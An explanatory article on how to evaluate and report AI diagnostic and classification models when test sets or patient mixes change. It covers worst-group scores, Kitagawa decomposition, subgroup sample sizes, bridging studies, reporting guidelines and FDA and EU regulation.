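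Wildlife software now in use handles rare animals partly by giving a broader group instead of a species. Google released SpeciesNet, a classifier trained on more than 65 million camera photographs, as open-source software in 2025. When it can't identify the species confidently, it can give a broader answer, such as the cat family, and it can rule out animals not known to live in the country where the camera stands. Evaluators have to decide how to count a broad answer, much as eye clinics have to decide how to count an ungradable photograph. "Cat family" may be good enough for a survey of predators but useless for a count of leopards.

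### The worst region

In another WILDS task, a network classifies the building or land in a satellite image into one of 62 uses, such as hospital or farm. It is trained on older images and tested on newer ones, and the main score is its accuracy in the world region where it does worst.

| | Test images from the training years | Later images |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% |

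The average fell by 7 points and the worst-region score by 26. On the later images, Africa scored worst, and the other four regions scored between 55% and 59%. Africa supplied only 12% of those images, so raising its score to match the others would have increased the average by less than 3 points. A developer watching the average would have had little reason to improve the model's performance in Africa.

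Africa's small share of the training images (2%) can't fully explain its low score, because Oceania also had about 2% and scored highest. Another factor must matter, perhaps how much buildings in Africa differ from those elsewhere or how much they changed between the two periods.

Koh and colleagues tried to improve accuracy in the worst region with group DRO, which gives extra weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest error. Worst-region accuracy was 30.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's 32.3%. Networks first trained on huge collections of captioned pictures did far better. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used one of these and reached about 52% in the worst region, and about 52% averaged over species at new wildlife cameras.

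### Should the worst score replace the average?

A worst-group score is useful because good results on other groups can't hide a failing one. Salaudeen and colleagues found in 2025 that networks with better average accuracy did worse on most of a hospital's X-rays, so the average looks even less trustworthy as the only guide to choosing a model.

But replacing the average with the worst-region score would discard too much information. If one satellite network were right on 32% of African images and 56% of all others, and another were right on 34% everywhere, the second would have the better worst-region score, but almost everyone should prefer the first. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared many training methods and found that improving worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, such as the share of a model's positive answers that are right.

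The worst-group score is also unstable and biased downward. Each group's measured accuracy has random error, and the group with the lowest figure tends to be one that scored below its true accuracy by chance. The next table is for a hypothetical model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% in every group.

| | 100 cases per group | 1,000 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical worst score among 5 groups | 75% | 78.5% |
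| Typical worst score among 20 groups | 72.5% | 78% |

With 20 groups of 100 cases, a model that is equally accurate on every group appears, by chance, to have one that lags by 7 or 8 points. An evaluator can remove this bias by using half the cases to find the worst group and the other half to score it, but each half then has a larger margin of error. The worst group's score also depends on how the evaluator divides the cases. Scoring satellite images by country instead of by continent would almost certainly lower the worst score, even if the network stayed the same.

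Waymo's results show how quickly the worst group can change. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that, of the four cities in the insurance institute's study, Waymo crashed more often than people only in Austin. The study used miles from 2021 to 2024, but Waymo began driverless trips in Austin only in 2024, so the Austin figure probably rests on few miles. If a city had 200,000 miles, a single crash would put its rate at 5 per million miles, above the human average of 4.06. At Waymo's overall crash rate, the chance of at least one crash in that distance would be 23%.

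Waymo's own figures through June 2026, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, show an 84% reduction in injury crashes there, better than the company's average. The two sources count different kinds of crash, so the comparison is not exact, but a regulator who had ranked cities by the worst score in the earlier data would have worried about Austin. Los Angeles is now the weakest city, and its 65% reduction is little reason to stop the service.

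A worst-group score works better as a minimum requirement than as a replacement for the average. Regulators or developers would choose in advance the groups where failure does serious harm, and collect enough cases in each to measure performance. Freeway closures can be named in advance, failures there do serious harm, and staged tests could supply enough cases. Regulators and developers would still need the average to estimate how many people a fleet injures or spares in a year.

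## How to report results when the test set changes

A developer publishes an accuracy of 93.25% for a diagnostic model, A. A year later it publishes 90.2% for a new model, B, on a wider test set. These two figures can't show whether the product has got worse, because the developer changed both the model and the test patients, but a hospital that sees only the figures will probably conclude that it has. In the example below, B is the better model for any clinic where more than about 6% of patients are rare cases.

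### Name the population and the subgroups before testing

The evaluator first writes down who the model is for and what share of those people fall into each kind of case, citing a source for the shares, such as a year of hospital records. Without these shares, nobody can tell whether the new test set is more realistic than the old one.

Next, the evaluator names the subgroups to report. This has to happen before the results are in, because someone who has seen them can nearly always find a subgroup that makes the model look good or bad. The list should be short and include groups in which a failure would do serious harm and groups that clinicians expect to be difficult. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023), by the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti, recommends that developers write the analysis plan in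 advance and freeze the model before anyone collects or unmasks the test data. The plan should specify the decision threshold and how to count inputs that the model can't grade, since either choice can change a score by several points.

The plan can also set a minimum score for each subgroup. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) consulted 92 experts over several rounds to compile 124 recommendations for testing software that analyses videos of operations. One is to define, before testing, the failures that would rule out using the software even if its average score is high.

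### Run both models on both test sets

As in the first worked example, A is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 5% of the old test set and 20% of the new one. Suppose B is right on 94% of common cases and 75% of rare ones.

| Accuracy | Old test set (5% rare) | New test set (20% rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93.25% | 88.0% |
| Model B | 93.05% | 90.2% |

The developer published A's result on the old set and B's on the new one. A beats B by 0.2 points on the old set, and B beats A by 2.2 points on the new one. B scores one point lower than A on common cases and 15 points higher on rare ones. If s is the share of rare cases, B's overall lead in points is 15s − (1 − s), or 16s − 1, which is positive when s is above 6.25%. A clinic that knows its own share of rare cases needs only the subgroup scores to pick the right model.

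Testing both models on the same patients also makes the comparison more precise. Chen and colleagues call this the key to removing chance differences in how hard the cases are. Suppose the new set has 1,000 patients, and only B is right on 41 of them and only A is right on 19. The models do equally well on the rest, so only these 60 patients affect the comparison. B leads by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.7. If the developer had tested each model on its own set of 1,000 patients, the interval would run from −0.5 to 4.9, and the lead could be due to chance.

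### When the old model or test set is gone

A developer that has lost the old test set but still has model A can run A on the new set and compare its score with B's, which is enough to choose between the models for the new mix of patients. If the developer has lost A but kept the old set, it can run B on the old set and compare the result with A's published score.

Some blood tests are harder to repeat because testing uses up the sample, and a company may have changed the chemistry as well as the software. The company can then run a bridging study, which compares the two versions on a limited number of shared samples and uses the result to apply the old evidence to the new version. Medical Device Network reported that GRAIL planned such analyses for the updated version of Galleri.

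The calculation needs two rates from the shared samples:

new sensitivity = (old sensitivity × share of old detections that the new version repeats) + (share the old version missed × share of those that the new version finds)

In the English trial, Galleri detected 30.7% of cancers. If an updated version repeated 95% of those detections and found 3% of the missed cancers, its sensitivity would be (0.307 × 95%) + (0.693 × 3%) = 31.2%. If it found 10% of the missed cancers, its sensitivity would be 36.1%. The 95%, 3% and 10% are invented, but the difference between the two results shows why a bridging study must include cancers that the old version missed. A study limited to samples that first tested positive could measure only how many detections the new version lost.

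High agreement between two versions can also be misleading when most people are healthy. In the English trial, 10,000 tests produced about 44 false alarms among 9,845 people without a cancer diagnosis. Suppose the new version repeats 90% of those false alarms and adds new ones in 0.2% of the people the old version had cleared. The two versions agree on 99.8% of the people without cancer, but false alarms rise by a third, to 59. If the number of cancers found stays the same, the positive predictive value falls from 52% to 45%. A bridging study with 1,000 cancer-free samples would include two of the new false alarms on average, and about one time in seven it would include none.

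### A table for every subgroup

The next table gives enough detail about the new test set for a hospital to recalculate the headline score for its own patients. Rare cases make up 10% of the clinic's cases, so the developer over-sampled them in the 2,000-case test set. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Cases | Prevalence | Share of test set | Share of population | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
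| Common | 1,600 | 8% | 80% | 90% | 95% (94–96) | 94% (93–95) |
| Rare | 400 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 60% (55–65) | 75% (71–79) |
| All, as in the test set | 2,000 | 12.4% | 100% | – | 88.0% (87–89) | 90.2% (89–91) |
| All, weighted to the population | 2,000 | 10.2% | – | 100% | 91.5% (90–93) | 92.1% (91–93) |

The last row gives the headline score the clinic should expect, and B leads by only 0.6 points there. A reader who saw only the row above would expect a lead nearly four times as large.

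Prevalence needs its own column because some measures depend on it. Roller and colleagues scored their intensive-care model with the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. The score was 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. A model that guesses at random gets a score about equal to the prevalence, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients, so part of the gap probably comes from prevalence. Prevalence can't explain all of it, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence and was also lower for Black patients (0.86 against 0.89).

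For screening, *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) asks evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values at the prevalence of the real screening programme, along with the threshold used. It also asks for the proportion of people whose images the software didn't analyse.

### Splitting the change into two parts

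The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 for splitting the difference between two rates, such as the death rates of two populations with different ages. It works equally well for test scores:

- composition = sum over subgroups of (change in share × mean of the two scores)
- performance = sum over subgroups of (mean of the two shares × change in score)

The two parts add up exactly to the change in the headline score. For the published fall from 93.25% to 90.2%, they are:

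| | Change in share | Mean score | Composition | Mean share | Change in score | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | −15 points | 94.5% | −14.175 | 87.5% | −1 point | −0.875 |
| Rare | +15 points | 67.5% | +10.125 | 12.5% | +15 points | +1.875 |
| **Total** | | | **−4.05** | | | **+1.00** |

The change in case mix lowered the score by 4.05 points, and the change of model raised it by 1.00, which leaves the published fall of 3.05. Only the total in the composition column is meaningful. The −14.175 for common cases can't be interpreted on its own, because their share can fall only if the share of rare cases rises.

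B is 0.2 points worse than A on the old mix and 2.2 points better on the new one, and the +1.00 from Kitagawa's formula is the average of the two. Similarly, the −4.05 is the average of the 5.25 points that A loses when the mix changes and the 2.85 that B loses. A clinic with few rare cases could wrongly conclude from the +1.00 that B would suit it better. The split is a good one-line explanation of why the published score fell, but the developer should print the four figures beside it.

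The split also assumes that rare cases in the new set are about as hard as those in the old one. The developer can check this by comparing A's scores on the two. If A scores 60% on the old set's rare cases and 50% on the new set's, the model can't be responsible for the drop. The new cases are harder, their photographs are worse or their labels contain more errors. B's 75% on the new set's rare cases is then 25 points above A's score, but Kitagawa's formula would attribute only 15 points to the new model.

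Dividing the cases into finer subgroups can also change the result. If the rare cases include two diseases and the harder one becomes more common in the new test set, the formula will attribute the resulting drop in score to a change in the model's performance unless the developer separates the two diseases. The method works only for scores that are weighted averages, so a change in AUC requires the case-mix methods for risk scores.

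### How many cases a subgroup needs

A score on a small subgroup is imprecise. If a model is right on 18 of 20 cases, its measured accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The number of cases needed to estimate a score p to within m, with 95% confidence, is about 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ m². For a score of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 138 cases.

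The next table shows how long a representative sample takes to reach such numbers for a condition that 1 patient in 500 has.

| Cases with the condition | Right | 95% interval | Consecutive patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70%–97% | 10,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79%–96% | 25,000 |
| 140 | 126 | 84%–94% | 70,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87%–92% | 250,000 |

The Ontario hospital group that tested a commercial X-ray product takes about 41,000 chest X-rays a year. To collect 140 cases of the condition, it would need every X-ray it took for more than a year and a half, and it would have to label enough of them to find those cases.

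Most evaluators need two samples, a representative one of consecutive patients for the headline score and an enriched one for the rare groups. Chalkidou and colleagues suggest a hybrid design in which the evaluator takes everyone who came through the programme over some period, keeps all those with the disease, and draws a random sample of those without. The sick and healthy people then come from the same clinics and queue, which avoids much of the spectrum effect of recruiting them separately. However, the sample includes a narrower range of healthy people, so specificity is less certain than in a full consecutive sample.

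The evaluator should report the representative sample and the added rare cases separately, or weight them when combining them, as driverless-car engineers do with the dangerous situations they stage in tests. Suppose a representative sample of 2,000 patients includes 100 rare cases, and the evaluator adds 400 more. Pooling all 2,400 without weights gives model A a score of 87.7%, which doesn't reflect any particular clinic's mix of patients. Weighting the rare cases back to 5% gives 93.25%. The extra 400 cases shrink the margin of error on rare cases from about 10 points to 4, but the margin on the weighted overall score stays at about 1 point.

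These formulas assume that the cases are unrelated. Test sets often contain several images of one patient, and a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. Reinke and colleagues measured the effect on software that outlines surgical instruments, using 2,231 video frames from ten operations. They calculated the intervals once by repeatedly resampling individual frames at random, and again by resampling whole operations and then frames within them. The intervals from whole operations were typically 2.3 times as wide. Since interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the 2,231 frames carried about as much information as 420 unrelated images. For software that recognises surgical actions, the interval for the main score was 13 times as wide.

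How cases are grouped also affects which model ranks first. Reinke and colleagues ranked ten instrument-outlining algorithms by their 5th-percentile score, which reflects near-worst performance. They first computed it over all frames, then combined the frames in five other ways, such as by operation or by phase of an operation. A different algorithm came first in 80% of the alternative rankings. If the rule for combining scores changes along with the test set, part of the change in score may come from the rule, so an evaluator should keep the old rule or report results under both.

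### Many subgroups and repeated tests

If an evaluator compares each subgroup with the rest at the usual 5% significance level, a model that is equally good on everyone will still show a significant difference in about one comparison in 20. With 20 separate subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 subgroups is tested at the 0.25% level.

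The correction makes real failures easier to miss. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in general and 68% in a subgroup with 100 test cases. The evaluator would detect the gap about four times in five at the 5% level, but only about half the time at the 0.25% level. Missing a dangerous weakness is usually worse than investigating a harmless fluctuation. A sensible compromise is to test the few subgroups named in advance at the 5% level and check any gap elsewhere on new cases before acting on it. The evaluator also shouldn't call two groups equal just because the difference isn't significant. Roller and colleagues found no significant difference between White and Asian patients, but Asian patients made up only 2% of their data.

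Another way to deal with small subgroups is to combine information across them. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Each subgroup's estimate is a compromise between its own score and the overall score:

estimate = w × subgroup's own score + (1 − w) × overall score

The weight w is the variance in true scores across subgroups divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. Suppose the overall score is 80% and true subgroup scores typically differ from it by about 5 points. A subgroup that scores 60% on 20 cases has a weight of 0.24, so its estimate is 75%. If it scores 60% on 400 cases instead, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 63%.

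Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average and makes it less likely that a group looks far behind only by chance. But if the model fails on a small group, pooling also pulls that group's estimate towards the average, and such a group may be the reason for building the new test set. Reports should always show the raw count, such as 12 right of 20, next to the pooled estimate. Merging several rare diseases into one "rare" row can also hide a failure on one of them.

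Each reuse of a test set makes its results less trustworthy. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80%. The developer tests them on the same 1,000 cases and picks the best. If their errors were unrelated, the chosen version would typically score about 82.4%. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it grows with each round of testing. Chalkidou and colleagues want developers to test only a limited number of versions on one set and to state in advance how they will choose them. Chen and colleagues mention a remedy, still under study, that adds a little random noise to the test data at each use so that a model can't adapt to the data's quirks.

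A new test set gives the developer a good opportunity to keep some cases sealed for the final model and use the rest openly to find weak subgroups and retrain. As Chalkidou and colleagues point out, the same people return for screening every few years, so a set of recent images can include people whose older images helped to train the model. The evaluator therefore has to check whether anyone appears in both the training and test sets, as well as checking the dates of the images.

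### Why a gap between subgroups is hard to interpret

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, built on unlimited and fully representative data, will generally score differently on groups whose members differ. A low score on one subgroup therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is defective or unfair, though many readers would take it that way.

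Suppose a model detects 95% of advanced disease and 55% of early disease in every region of a country. In the north, 60% of people with the disease have it in an advanced form, and in the south 30% do. The model's sensitivity is then 79% in the north and 67% in the south, only because the mix of early and advanced disease differs. The north may have more advanced disease because people there struggle to see a doctor. If so, the model scores higher in the region with worse access to care, and a developer who tried to equalise the two scores would be correcting the model when the problem is access to doctors.

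As an extra check, Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population to resemble the subgroup in some respect, such as the patients' recorded characteristics, and comparing the model's score on this reweighted population with its score on the subgroup. In the example, reweighting everyone to the south's mix of early and advanced disease gives 67%, the same as the south's score, so the mix explains the gap. If a difference remained, something besides the mix would be affecting the model's score in the south.

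The check works only if the evaluator matches on the right thing. Matching on recorded characteristics accounts for the gap if people with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group. It generally fails if one group faces an unrecorded risk, such as polluted air. In US census data, matching on recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, but it generally didn't explain the gaps when the model predicted who had public health insurance.

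A bad model can also pass the check. If the model detected only 20% of early disease in both regions, matching on stage would still explain the gap completely, because the model would be equally bad in both regions for patients at the same stage. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the check only as an addition to ordinary subgroup scores. The check can also mislead when people enter the data in ways that depend on both their illness and their group, as may have happened with the biopsied lesions in the Stanford skin-disease set. An evaluator then can't trust either the raw gap or the reweighted one without knowing how people were selected.

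The raw score still matters most for decisions about patients, because a clinic in the south would miss a third of its sick patients whatever the explanation. The reweighted score then helps decide whether to improve the model or look for the cause elsewhere.

### Tracing a change in score to its cause

Kitagawa's split requires someone to define the subgroups first. Several recent methods search for the affected patients automatically. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents one called SHIFT, which compares a model's results at its original hospital and a new one. It splits the change in accuracy into a part due to different patients and a part due to a different relationship between patients' recorded data and their outcomes. This is close to the split into composition and performance, except that it measures composition with the old scores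 and performance with the new shares. For models A and B, this would give −5.25 for composition and +2.20 for performance, instead of −4.05 and +1.00.

SHIFT then searches for any subgroup whose accuracy drops by more than a tolerance the user has set, and tests which recorded facts could explain the drop. The user also sets the smallest subgroup to report, which limits trivial findings.

In one test, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned readmission from a university hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records in different ways. After they corrected it, the loss that SHIFT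 had attributed to different patients was no longer significant. A developer who had only retrained the model might never have found the error.

SHIFT also helped with a model that predicts insurance coverage, which the researchers built on census data from Nebraska and applied to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using the variables SHIFT had flagged, raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.75. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.73, and the intervals for the two updates overlap.

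SHIFT has weaknesses that matter for small test sets. It lists a fact as a possible explanation whenever its test can't rule that fact out, so it tends to list more facts when it has less data. In one simulation, it detected a real change in the link between facts and outcomes in only 56% of runs, though two standard methods did worse, at 26% and 6%.

*ShapShift* (2026) describes a narrower method, which attributes a change in a model's predictions to changes in particular subgroups. It uses Shapley values, which average the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could have happened. Kitagawa's formula is the simplest case, with only two changes, one in the mix and one in the scores. Because the method explains changes in predictions rather than errors, an evaluator could use it at a new hospital before anyone knows the true diagnoses, but it can't show whether the model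 has become less accurate.

*TRACE* (2026) covers the case in which a developer replaces a model with one trained on newer data and wants to know how the change will affect the original patients. It uses four parts, including how much the two models' outputs differ and how much the data have shifted, to calculate an upper limit on how much the error could change. The developer can use this limit to decide when a replacement needs closer testing, but a large value could mean that the new model is either much better or much worse.

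### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers who publish a diagnostic model have several checklists to follow. One of these, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), sets out the minimum that a study of an AI test's accuracy should report. Its first items, reproduced in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, include at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, the test's intended use, and how it fits into existing work.

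For models that predict a risk, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) asks researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups, and to identify differences between the development data and the evaluation data. Of the published guidelines, it comes closest to requiring the comparison needed when a test set changes.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which concern the data themselves. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, more than 350 people from 58 countries took part in four rounds of voting. Under the recommendations, people who compile a dataset should openly state its limitations and biases, and people who build models should actively look for ways bias could enter.

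A developer could follow all of these guidelines and still mislead hospitals by publishing A's old score in one paper and B's new score in another, because each guideline mainly covers what a single study should contain. To avoid this, the developer would also have to publish the four-way comparison.

Many researchers don't report the basics. Reinke and colleagues screened 46 surgical AI papers from a leading 2023 conference. Only one gave confidence intervals, and 59% didn't fully report the size of their datasets. The same team checked 89 papers from the 2025 conference and found no general improvement. The share of papers that didn't make clear whether anyone had already used the test set rose from 37% to 74%, although only one person screened the later papers.

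### Regulators

Roller and colleagues cite a rule in the EU's AI Act that the instructions for a high-risk system must include its performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate. They suggest a document like the leaflet in a box of medicine, with subgroup scores, a summary of the training data and warnings about groups that had too few cases. They warn that the leaflet must not become an excuse for leaving a known weakness in place.

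In the United States, the FDA's main advice on AI-enabled devices is a 67-page draft from January 2025. It covers a product's whole life, from design to management after sale (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* put the final version on its "B-list" of documents that the agency will publish if resources permit. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. Two days later, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The priority may be the 2025 draft or another AI document, but manufacturers should probably plan on the draft for now.

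The rules on planned changes are further along. A company that has tested its model on a wider range of patients and found a weak subgroup will want to retrain it. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on such changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes which changes a company will make to an AI-enabled device and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance isn't legally binding.

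This procedure fits naturally in a change control plan. The company could commit in advance to testing the old and new versions on the same patients, meeting a minimum score in each named subgroup, and using a sealed set of cases for each update. Without the sealed cases, a company that retrains every few months would soon be choosing versions that happened to score well on a familiar test set.

Generative models, which write free text instead of answering yes or no, are harder to fit into such a plan because their intended use is broad. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that contain them and asked for comments on how to evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper lists a drop in performance from test environments to real use as a specific risk of these devices.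 The paper also proposes rating each device partly by how much it does and how independently it acts.
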